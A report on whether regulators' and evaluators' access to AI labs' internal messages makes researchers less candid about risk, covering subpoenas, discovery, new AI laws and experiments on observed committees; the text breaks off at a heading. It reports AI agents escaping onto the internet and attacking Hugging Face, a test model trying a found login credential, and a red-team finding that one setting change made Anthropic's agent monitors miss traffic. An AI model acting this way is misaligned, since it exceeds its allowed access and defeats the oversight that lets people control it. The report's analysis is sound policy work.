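# Does regulator access to internal messages discourage candid safety discussion in AI labs?

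## Who can read an AI lab's internal messages

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to look for dangerous behaviour in them. Much of this work happens in writing, as staff argue over test results in chat channels, comment on one another's drafts and email each other their concerns. Few outsiders used to take an interest in these messages. Since the summer of 2026, though, US federal and state authorities have demanded records of how the labs test and contain their models, and outside evaluators have spent time inside at least one lab. This report examines whether that access, or the prospect of it, makes researchers less candid about risk.

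Suppose a researcher notices that a model under test has tried a login credential it found on a public website. The monitoring system raised no alarm, and she isn't sure whether it matters. She could post in the team channel that the test environment looks poorly isolated, ask whether anyone else has seen this, and perhaps have an answer in ten minutes. She could also wait until she is certain, mention it at lunch, or write something so hedged that nobody acts on it. A chilling effect occurs if she holds back a lawful and useful message because she fears the consequences. How much she has to fear depends partly on who can obtain the message and what they can do with it, which she may know only vaguely.

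Most ways of obtaining her message involve the same few legal procedures. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. A civil investigative demand lets a US agency require documents or testimony before anyone has filed a lawsuit.

Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit or an investigation, it must also keep any records that might be relevant, and its lawyers normally send staff a notice to stop deleting them. From then on, the researcher cannot delete her post, even if she later finds it clumsy. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

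Legal privilege limits access to internal messages by keeping certain communications from being demanded or used as evidence. The most relevant kind covers confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It is narrower than many employees suppose. It protects what someone told the lawyer, but people can still be questioned about the underlying facts, and adding a lawyer to an engineering thread does not make the thread privileged. The privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up without asking the employee. One engineer's message to another about a leaky test environment would ordinarily not be privileged.

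### Federal agencies

Many of the current demands go back to one incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in July 2026 agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of it from Hugging Face.

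The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has the best-documented federal route to what staff wrote about such events. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 57b–1*, it may issue a civil investigative demand once it has reason to believe that someone may hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient can be a company or an individual, and need not be a suspect. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and describe each class of documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them. The statutory definition of documentary material includes any "communication", and the FTC's rules, in the copy at CustomsMobile, extend it to electronically stored information of every kind, so both clearly cover chat posts.

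A company that receives an FTC demand for documents normally has at most 20 days to ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. If the company complies, someone with knowledge of the search must swear that it has produced everything the demand covers. If it refuses, the FTC must petition a federal district court to order compliance, because the agency cannot impose a fine itself. A company that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt. The FTC can also take testimony under oath, including testimony about documents. A researcher called to testify may bring a lawyer and may refuse to answer on grounds of privilege, including the privilege against self-incrimination, but not because she regrets how she worded something.

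The FTC used this power on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Its demands ran to more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and OpenAI promised to engage constructively (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and its spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

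The reported categories are subjects rather than types of record, so they don't show whether the FTC has specifically asked for chat threads. Given the definitions above, a request for documents about security incidents very likely covers them. Investigators may read only some of these threads, because the FTC and the company usually negotiate whose accounts will be searched and with which search terms. A researcher whose account isn't searched may never have a message handed over.

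Once the material reaches the FTC, the U.S. Code's *§ 57b–2* controls where it can go. A designated custodian holds it, and by default only authorised FTC staff may examine it without the company's consent. The public cannot get it through a freedom-of-information request. But the exceptions are wide:

- Either house of Congress, or any committee, can obtain it. The FTC must notify the company of the request if the company marked the information confidential, but the company has no veto.
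- Other federal law enforcement agencies can have copies on written request, and state agencies can have them too, if an officer certifies that the agency will keep them in confidence and use them only for official law enforcement purposes. Foreign agencies face stricter conditions.
- The FTC can use it as evidence in its own proceedings and in court, where the rules of the tribunal decide how much becomes public.

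When the case ends, the company can ask for its documents back, except for copies the custodian made and anything that has entered the record. The researcher therefore has fairly good protection against publication of her post, but little against its use by other enforcers. An agency that obtained the post in a consumer-protection inquiry could pass it to a prosecutor pursuing a different case.

### State attorneys general

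Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can usually investigate companies under the state's consumer-protection law. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of attorneys general (42, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*). A source in the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* said the subpoena sought internal company policies, among many other things. GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats* reports that Florida's attorney general has issued subpoenas about how OpenAI handles users' threats of harm, and is running a criminal investigation alongside the civil one.

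The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is the subpoena that bears most directly on candour. Dated 20 August, it gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer sixteen requests, most of which concern the July attack and similar incidents. The eighth, however, requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who "has raised any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing, and the ninth demands all documents relating to those concerns. Neither request has a start date or is limited to the July attack.

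This is close to a worst case for the researcher in the example. If she posts her message and the lab receives such a request, her name goes on a list sent to a prosecutor's office, with the message attached. The Attorney General may well be on her side, since people who raised concerns make good witnesses against a company that ignored them, and nothing in the request suggests that the state would hold a concern against the person who raised it. Still, she has reason to notice that saying nothing would keep her off the list.

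The Alabama subpoena also defines the material it covers broadly. "Communication" includes emails, text messages, notes and recordings of speech. Each draft that differs from another, even by one person's marginal note, counts as a separate document. OpenAI must supply, where they exist, the blind-copied recipients of each email, the times each file was created and last changed, and the name of the last person to edit it. For any relevant document that no longer exists, OpenAI must state who destroyed it, when, how and why. If it withholds something as privileged, it must log the author, recipients and subject, so investigators can still see who discussed what. A spoken remark produces no document unless somebody records it or writes it down, but an investigator could still ask those present about it under oath.

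It is less certain that a state will get what it asks for. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more detail about the security of the models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

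That is one side's account of a dispute. If it is right, California had received almost none of OpenAI's internal messages when it sued. A regulator with the legal power to read messages can wait months or years to see them, and a large company with good lawyers can prolong the wait. The lawsuit now lets the state use discovery, with a judge to settle objections.

The claims in the complaint also give the state a strong reason to want internal messages. The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, of ignoring or missing warning signs, and of having an internal culture that put growth first. Messages showing what staff knew and whom they told would be natural evidence for these claims. The state already quotes a warning about loss of control from current and former OpenAI employees to support its case.

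### Legislatures and private lawsuits

A committee of the US Congress can subpoena a lab's messages without suspecting the lab of breaking the law. It needs a legitimate legislative purpose, which AI safety would easily provide. Congress does not consider itself bound by attorney-client privilege, although committees often respect it. Committees also don't have the FTC's duty of confidentiality, so they may publish what they get. In July 2020, the House antitrust subcommittee published emails in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram. A witness who defies a congressional subpoena risks a criminal contempt charge and up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and politics affects whether a committee pursues a charge. A committee can also ask the FTC for material the FTC already holds.

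Private lawsuits have a lower threshold and probably a longer reach. Anyone with a plausible legal claim can sue, including a harmed user's family, a rival or a former employee. If the company sells shares to the public, its shareholders can sue too. Under the federal rules, a party can then demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, which routinely includes internal messages. The other side's lawyers and the experts they hire read them first. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who else may see sensitive documents, and judges often do so in cases between companies, but documents that become trial exhibits generally become public.

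The heaviest penalties in discovery are for losing messages. If a company loses electronic messages because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be replaced, a federal judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the judge finds that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the messages, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, or may decide the case against it. A lab that is already a defendant therefore has strong reasons to keep every message, including half-formed worries, and little freedom to promise staff that messages in a channel will be deleted.

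### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, its own powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess the company's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the information it has received is insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The evaluation can include access to the source code.

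The Commission can therefore request information because of a question about compliance or risk, even if no one has suffered harm. Staff messages are not on the Act's list of required documents, but the phrase about additional information is broad enough that the Commission could ask for a message thread on whether a particular safety test was sound. A company could answer many such questions with a formal report, however, and Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for a surprise search of its offices. Officials who receive the material must protect confidential business information and trade secrets. The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request, or gives incorrect or misleading information, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This direct penalty is much heavier than what the FTC can impose for an unanswered demand.

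Many labs meet their duties by following a Code of Practice that elaborates the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Signatories must also generally have independent outside evaluators test each new frontier model, and give them adequate access, information and time. The recommended access period is at least twenty business days before release. The information the Code describes is about the model: its specification, training data and earlier test results. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, may receive more information requests from the Commission, because it will know less about how they comply.

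The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only four months ago, in August 2026, and it is still unclear how far the AI Office will use Article 91. For now, researchers in London or San Francisco have more reason to think about American lawyers reading their messages than about the AI Office doing so.

### What the new US safety laws open

Statutes written for advanced AI give less access to a lab's internal messages than some other laws do. California's SB 53, in force in 2026, applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with extra duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Kodama and Chen, large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office a summary, normally every three months,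 of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally.

Companies write all of these documents for the purpose, after review by lawyers and managers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the summaries omit the underlying evaluation data and that the law has no mechanism for independent verification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires companies to register and to report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, but on Kwon and Casper's reading it also lacks independent verification. Neither law gives inspectors a right to read a team's internal messages.

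Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even the July attack fell outside SB 53's mandatory reporting, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

SB 53 may still give the state indirect access to internal messages. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the state's Attorney General. To prove that a lab departed from its framework, the Attorney General would want to know what staff were saying at the time and would request their messages with an ordinary subpoena. Every public promise about safety therefore makes private discussion of that promise more relevant to an investigator. In the OpenAI case, California led with two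 far older laws rather than SB 53, citing its unfair competition law and public nuisance statute in the caption of its complaint.

Some bills would give regulators more than summaries. Kwon and Casper describe the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That access would not include correspondence. Goyal and colleagues note that other federal proposals include compulsory audits. Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act are also part of this debate over inspection and audits. Either measure's effect on the researcher would depend on whether auditors had a right to see only test results and compliance records or anything they judged necessary. With the broader access, her post could become audit evidence. Otherwise, as under SB 53, auditors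 could not demand it, but it could still be subpoenaed.

### Evaluators who come in by agreement

Some outsiders read a lab's material because the lab invites them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with some of the access its employees have. Other evaluators come for a single investigation. No law requires these visits, so the lab and the evaluator negotiate the terms, including whether the evaluator can read internal messages.

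The July attack led to one such visit, which OpenAI tightly restricted, according to Goyal and colleagues. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices on seven questions settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the attack. Such evaluators cannot compel a lab to provide anything, and the lab faces no legal penalty for refusing.

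The White House has encouraged more outside review of AI labs. Duball reported in early October that OpenAI was among the developers that accepted a nonbinding framework with commitments to internal oversight and independent auditing. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, which the company described as a breach of its procedures. So the company decides what outside evaluators may read, and employees who share more without its permission risk dismissal.

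What a researcher tells an evaluator can reach other people through the evaluator's notes, even though evaluators may seem the safest of these readers because they want to understand the model and have no power to punish anyone. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, named the evaluation organisation METR alongside the two labs in the FTC's investigation, and the agency planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations after the first two. A civil investigative demand can cover notes of a frank conversation like any other document, and a confidentiality agreement does not by itself defeat it. A researcher who speaks freely to an evaluator is therefore relying on the evaluator to be discreet and to keep few records. A later section discusses what the parties can do about this in their agreements.

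### Prompts to AI assistants

Staff at AI labs do a good deal of their thinking in conversation with AI systems. A researcher might paste a monitoring log into an assistant and ask whether it is as bad as it looks, because she does not want to alarm her colleagues yet. She may think of this as closer to private notes than to correspondence, but two court rulings from 2026 suggest that she cannot count on courts to treat it that way.

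The defendant in *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud prosecution in New York, used Anthropic's assistant Claude to work through his defence and then gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that prosecutors could read the documents. Attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and the service's terms gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply either, because his lawyers had not directed the work. A month later, in a dispute over the South Korean games company Krafton, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery drew on the chief executive's exchanges with ChatGPT, in which he had looked for ways to avoid paying up to $250 million to the sellers of a studio Krafton had bought.

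Krafton shows that a chat log can be evidence of what someone intended, much as an email can. Heppner concerns legal privilege, the exception people might hope would protect such logs. Rakoff left open that the result could differ if a lawyer had told the client to use the tool, and a company's own secure system might support a better claim to confidentiality than a consumer account. But these qualifications help only someone seeking legal advice, and a prompt about a leaky test environment is an engineering record. If the assistant runs on the lab's own systems, the lab holds the log, and an order like Alabama's, which covers any record "however and wherever created", would include it.

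### The routes compared

The table sets the routes side by side for a message like the researcher's, an unprivileged post about a possible risk.

| Route | Who reads | What triggers it | Does it reach messages? | Who may see them next | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Authorised FTC staff | Reason to believe someone holds relevant material | Yes, if the demand describes them | Congress; federal, state and some foreign law enforcement; courts | Contempt, after a court order to comply |
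| State attorney general's subpoena | The state's lawyers and investigators | An investigation, usually under consumer-protection law | Yes; Alabama also asks who raised concerns | Depends on state law; courts if the state sues | Court enforcement; civil penalties if the state wins its case |
| Congressional subpoena | Committee members and staff | A legislative purpose | Yes | The public, if the committee publishes | Criminal contempt, if prosecutors act |
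| Private lawsuit | The opponent's lawyers and experts | A claim, then a discovery request | Yes, if relevant and proportionate | Limited by protective order; the public at trial | Sanctions, up to loss of the case for deliberate destruction |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and experts it appoints | A question about compliance or systemic risk | Possibly, as "additional information" | Other authorities under confidentiality duties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
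| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State offices | Fixed schedules and defined incidents | No; company-written reports and summaries | Public for frameworks; summaries are confidential | Under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation |
| Voluntary evaluation | Evaluators the lab invites | An agreement | Only if the lab agrees | Readers of the report; agencies that demand the evaluator's records | None in law; either side can walk away |
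| AI assistant logs | Whoever uses one of the compulsory routes above | The same triggers | Yes; privilege rarely applies | As for the route used | As for the route used |

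## How the prospect of being read changes what people write

The researcher who suspects a leaky test environment can protect herself from a future reader by saying nothing, by writing her message in softer or vaguer terms, or by raising the matter in a call or on an app that the lab does not record. Each leaves one fewer plain warning in the team channel, so someone counting messages could not easily tell them apart, even though some do more damage than others.

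### Silence, softer wording and unrecorded talk

Silence does the most harm, because nobody else gets to consider the problem. Often only people who know a lab's systems well can see the faults in its safeguards. In March 2026, METR sent one of its staff to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting turned out to make the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably miss it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's view that the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If an engineer noticed such a flaw and kept quiet, it might stay in place for months.

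Softer wording keeps the message but makes it harder to understand and find. General Motors (GM) took years to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. A 2008 presentation had advised GM staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2014), which drew on a report by Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay. A service bulletin on the switch also avoided the word "stall", so a technician who had diagnosed the fault correctly could not find the bulletin by searching for that word.

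Wording probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* explains that GM staff, who treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", had not connected the switch with the airbags. Some hedging is also accurate. A researcher who doesn't know whether a login attempt matters should say so, and hedging does harm only when she knows more than she writes.

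Unrecorded talk does the least immediate damage, since everyone on the call hears the whole warning, but it leaves the lab without a record. Another article on the World Socialist Web Site (2014) reports that some GM employees told Valukas they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. An engineer who joined GM a year later could not have looked up what was discussed at those meetings.

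This loss would matter most to an AI lab after an incident. Investigators can reconstruct what a model did from its transcripts and from saved versions of the model, both of which Charnock and colleagues list among the things an investigation may need. But these won't show whether an engineer had warned about the test environment two months earlier, or why the team decided to go ahead. An on-site evaluator can recover some of this by talking to people, although memories fade and people leave. Charnock and colleagues expect that employees may tell an evaluator more in informal conversation than through documented channels, including concerns they have not raised with management.

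A record doesn't help much if nobody finds it. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) says GM's files contained a 2007 police report that suggested a link between the switch and the airbags. The lawyers and engineers working on the airbag cases learned of it only a few months before Valukas reported. The article also says a few participants suggested a fear of retaliation. Employees could fear retaliation from their own managers even if no court could obtain their emails.

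### A simple model of the choice to write

These pressures might combine as follows. A warning that colleagues act on has value V. A researcher who speaks instead of writing keeps only a share s of that value, because fewer people hear her and they forget the details. Writing also raises the chance that someone acts on the warning by g, because a message is harder to ignore than a remark. The benefit of writing over speaking is therefore (1 − s)V + gV.

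Writing also has an expected cost, p × h × L. Here p is the chance that an outsider reads the message, h is the chance that this reading leads to harm, and L is the size of the loss if it does. She writes when

(1 − s)V + gV > p × h × L.

Suppose, for illustration, that V = 100, s = 0.7, g = 0.1 and L = 1,000. The benefit of writing is 30 + 10 = 40. If h = 0.1 and outsiders rarely see internal messages, so that p = 0.02, the expected loss is 2 and she writes. If new investigations raise p to 0.5, the expected loss rises to 50 and she stops. If a rule on how overseers may use what they read then cuts h to 0.02, the expected loss falls to 10 and she writes again, even though outsiders still read half of all messages.

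With these numbers and h at 0.1, she stops writing once p passes 0.4. An increase from 0.02 to 0.3 would not change whether she writes. Other people would have different thresholds, so the change across a whole lab would be more gradual. Her belief about p also matters, and news of a federal demand could raise that belief in engineers whose accounts no investigator will ever search.

The same calculation can include softer wording. Before any legal cost, a plain written warning is worth (1 + g)V = 110 and a spoken one is worth sV = 70. A hedged written message is assumed to keep four-fifths of the plain written warning's value, or 88, and to carry a fifth of its chance of harm. The table shows each option's value minus its expected cost.

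| Option | Outsiders rarely read (p = 0.02, h = 0.1) | Outsiders often read (p = 0.5, h = 0.1) | Outsiders often read, with limits on use (p = 0.5, h = 0.02) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write plainly | 108 | 60 | 100 |
| Write in softer terms | 87.6 | 78 | 86 |
| Speak | 70 | 70 | 70 |

On these assumptions, greater regulator access would first make the writer hedge her messages rather than switch to calls. That depends on hedging reducing the danger to her, which it might not, since a prosecutor could present a vague message as an attempt to hide something.

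Silence is never the best choice in the table because speaking has no downside there. In practice, a manager may resent an employee's concern however she raises it, and Alabama's request for the names of everyone who has "raised any concern" is not limited to written concerns.

The model leaves out several things. Most people type in chat channels all day out of habit, without estimating anything. Some would report a danger out of loyalty to colleagues or the public, whatever the consequences for themselves, and others would keep quiet because a manager told them to. The model also doesn't specify who bears the loss. The company would pay any damages, while the researcher risks embarrassment, a day of questioning under oath and perhaps her standing at work. She may therefore care much less about L than the company's lawyers do, and may feel pressure to stop writing mainly because of their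 advice.

V and L also vary from one message to the next. A warning about a catastrophic failure is worth more than a complaint about a noisy dashboard, but it could also be decisive evidence in a lawsuit. If L grows faster than V as the subject becomes more serious, the most serious warnings would be the first to disappear from the record, and the total number of messages might hardly change.

### The case for putting warnings in writing

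Stephen Casper, an AI researcher and a co-author of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argues in a 2023 post, *The 6D effect*, that companies take written warnings seriously because outsiders might read them.

Courts find it hard to hold a company liable for a risk when nobody can prove the company knew about it. As long as warnings stay oral, executives can say they never heard them. An emailed warning from an employee puts the company on notice, so it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. If the danger later hurts someone, the plaintiffs are likely to find the email in discovery and show it to a jury. Executives who foresee this have a reason to investigate or fix the problem now. Casper calls this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers", and thinks that one email can be enough to create it and that emails from the company's own staff have the most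 force.

The legal premise is sound. US courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew their product was dangerous and failed to warn users, according to Casper's July 2026 slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University. The slides' examples include the Ford Pinto case, in which a California appeals court in 1981 upheld punitive damages over a fuel tank whose weakness had shown up in Ford's own crash tests.

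Lawyers expect AI companies to face the same kind of evidence. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), a chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describes a hypothetical case. Engineers and product managers debate how heavily to hedge an AI system's answers, and the company chooses clarity because customers prefer it. A user then follows a recommendation with disastrous results. The plaintiffs obtain the debate in discovery and tell the jury that the company put speed ahead of safety, knowing that people would trust the system.

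Casper concludes from this argument that people whose employers take risks should insist on documenting discussions of the dangers, and should point to their warnings if the dangers come about. Casper also recommends that labs working on the most advanced AI have explicit policies of documenting all discussions of risk.

If Casper is right, the simple model has to let g depend on p. A written warning puts much more legal pressure on a company if investigators will probably read it than if no outsider ever will. Suppose that raising p from 0.02 to 0.5 also raises g from 0.1 to 0.3. The benefit of writing then grows from 40 to 60, which exceeds the cost of 50, so the researcher keeps writing. With the other numbers unchanged, this requires g to exceed 0.2. Wider access could therefore discourage or encourage plain warnings, depending on how much more often managers act on a warning when they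 expect an outsider to read it.

Casper acknowledges a weakness in this argument. The liability that makes a company act on a written warning also gives it a reason to keep employees from writing one, and many companies train staff in careful writing for that purpose. An employee who cares more about the danger than about her employer's legal position might write more as outside access grows, to put legal pressure on the company, while her colleagues write less.

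Readers raised several objections in reply to the post. One doubted that the email adds much. This reader argued that if an engineer is willing to testify that she warned the chief executive, the company will usually admit the conversation and say that other engineers disagreed with her. Claiming that the lack of a record proves she is lying would look far worse, because the company's own rules discouraged such records. A private diary or a remark to a spouse could also support her account. Another reader answered that managers will simply say they don't recall, and that whistleblowers keep paper trails because otherwise it is their word against the organisation's. The second reader seems right about cases where several managers have reason to say they don't remember. The email also reaches people who weren't part of the conversation.

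Another objection is that engineers' guesses about what might go wrong are mostly mistaken, but a skilled opposing lawyer can make even a harmless one look damning. The company may then spend millions showing that it was harmless, or pay to settle. One reader described a company lawyer who interrupted an email thread of wild speculation, reminded everyone that a court could obtain it, and asked them to follow the official procedure if they had direct knowledge of a real problem. Early warnings in AI safety are often speculation, though, and a rule that allows only direct knowledge would exclude the researcher's message about the login attempt. The lawyer's advice may be reasonable at a company whose products pose little danger.

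Written warnings can also lead a company to take the wrong precautions. A railway engineer wrote that train drivers used to be able to sound their horns more quietly in residential areas. Then someone pointed out in an email that this let drivers use the horn at a volume the rules did not allow. New trains have louder horns, which in this engineer's view save no lives but spare the lawyers from having to argue about the email. The account is unverified, but it illustrates how the 6D effect can work exactly as Casper describes and still leave people worse off.

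Others warned that an employee who defies a company's communication policy may lose her job, and that the company can argue it dismissed her for breaking a rule with a legitimate purpose.

The fear of creating evidence also affects companies' decisions about outside evaluators, since agencies and courts can demand an evaluator's records too. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If embedded assessments remain voluntary, a lab that invites evaluators in takes on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids, so some labs may offer less access or none.

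### When observation distorts judgement

People also want to look competent, which can affect their judgement even when they face no legal risk. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) models an expert who receives private evidence and then chooses between two actions. An employer learns whether the choice turned out well, and may or may not see the choice itself. The expert cares only about how able the employer thinks she is.

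Prat's abstract example can be applied to a reviewer who must judge whether an alert from a monitoring system is a false alarm or a real problem, which are equally likely. Half of all reviewers are skilled, but neither the employer nor the reviewer knows whether a given reviewer is. An unskilled reviewer's impression is right half the time in either case. A skilled reviewer's impression is always right when the alert is a false alarm, but right only half the time when the problem is real.

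A reviewer whose impression is "false alarm" is then skilled with probability 3/5, against 1/3 for one whose impression is "real problem". If the employer sees only whether the judgement was right, each reviewer does best to report her true impression, and she is right 5/8 of the time. If the employer also sees the report and expects it to be honest, a reviewer who reports "false alarm" is judged to be skilled with probability 2/3 if she is right and 1/2 if she is wrong. For a reviewer who reports "real problem", the probability is 1/2 if she is right and zero if she is wrong. Reporting "false alarm" therefore never makes a reviewer look worse, whatever her true impression, so honest reporting breaks down. Every reviewer reports "false alarm", which is right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is skilled.

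This result holds only if one answer is a much better sign of skill than the other. If skilled reviewers also recognised real problems at least three-quarters of the time, they would still report honestly, and the employer would gain by watching. Prat's model therefore doesn't imply that observation is generally harmful. It also doesn't imply that observed people keep quiet about danger, since the same reasoning would lead to too many warnings in a lab where colleagues admire whoever spots a hidden threat.

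Prat also considers employers who cannot always see how a decision turned out. The more likely they are to learn the outcome, the more they can observe the decision itself without encouraging conformity, because an expert who expects to be proved wrong has less to gain by bluffing. Prat infers that institutions should not reveal a decision before its consequences are visible, and cites Sweden's practice of withholding working papers until the government implements a decision. Legal discovery usually comes after an incident, when everyone knows what happened, but an embedded evaluator may read a discussion while it is still going on. Safety work poses a difficulty of its own, because when people heed a warning, there may be no accident to show that it was right.

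### An experiment on observed committees

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested a related theory on 132 students in Zurich. Earlier studies had used records of the US Federal Reserve's meetings, but those records don't show how much each member knew, which experimenters can control in a laboratory.

Students played 20 rounds in groups of two voters and one observer. The computer chose a blue or red jar with equal probability, and the voters had to decide which. A quarter of voters, on average, were "well-informed" and saw a ball that always matched the jar's colour. The rest saw a ball that matched it 55 per cent of the time. The two voters first sent each other a colour, then chatted freely for 90 seconds, then voted. The group chose blue unless both voted red. The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well-informed, and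 the voters' pay depended entirely on that estimate.

Fehrler and Hughes varied what the observer could see. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar.

| What the observer saw | Wrong overall | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong when the jar was blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group's decision only | 27.0% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| The decision and each vote | 30.8% | 46.1% | 15.5% |
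| The decision, votes and all messages | 33.3% | 50.7% | 15.8% |

Observation made groups much worse at switching away from the default when it was wrong, and better at keeping it when it was right. The overall difference between the top and bottom rows is 6.3 percentage points, which is modest given standard errors of 3.1 and 3.5 points. The effect on conversation was much larger. When the observer could not see the chat or the votes, 92 per cent of voters told their partner how well informed they were, and almost none of them lied. When the observer could read everything, only about half told their partner, and 51 per cent of those who claimed to be well informed were lying.

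The admission "I don't really know" disappeared. The researcher in the example would be admitting the same thing if she posted that she had seen something odd and was not sure it mattered. The experiment suggests that an audience may push people like her towards false confidence as well as silence. Hiding the chat but showing the votes restored most of the honesty about how well informed people were. But 19 per cent of well-informed voters then lied to their partners about the colour they had seen, apparently to stand out as better judges, and the groups did little better than under full observation.

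The experiment's conditions were harsher than those at any AI lab. The observer read every message as it appeared and graded each voter in every round, and the voters gained nothing from a correct group decision. Lab staff have reasons to want the right answer, and outsiders will never see most of their messages.

Later experiments give weaker support to the theory. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, compared two-person committees whose pay depended partly on an evaluator's opinion of their ability with committees whose pay did not. The theory predicted that the first kind would distort their decisions more often to look able, but both kinds distorted them equally often. Evaluators also learned more about the members' ability when they could read statements about how confident the members were. The evaluators never saw the committees'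 private discussions, so the experiment did not test what happens when outsiders read them.

*How Do Leaks Affect Political Decisions?* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2023) studied committees that were officially confidential but whose members could leak, the closest match to a lab whose messages might someday reach an outsider. In theory, the possibility of a leak should make people withhold as much as full publicity would. In the experiment, the threat favoured the status quo, as predicted, but participants still shared a lot of information, so leaks were frequent. People may therefore respond less to a possible reader than they would if they calculated carefully, at least at first. In Fehrler and Hughes's fully observed groups, the share of voters who kept quiet about how well informed they were rose from 46 per cent in the first ten rounds to 55 per cent in the last ten, as they gained experience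 of being judged.

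## When central bankers and officials learned their words would be released

Experienced professionals have careers to protect, unlike students guessing the colour of a jar. Better evidence on them comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the part of the US Federal Reserve that sets interest rates. In 1993, its members learned that the Fed had kept near-verbatim transcripts of meetings they thought were private, and that the public would eventually read them.

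### How the committee found out

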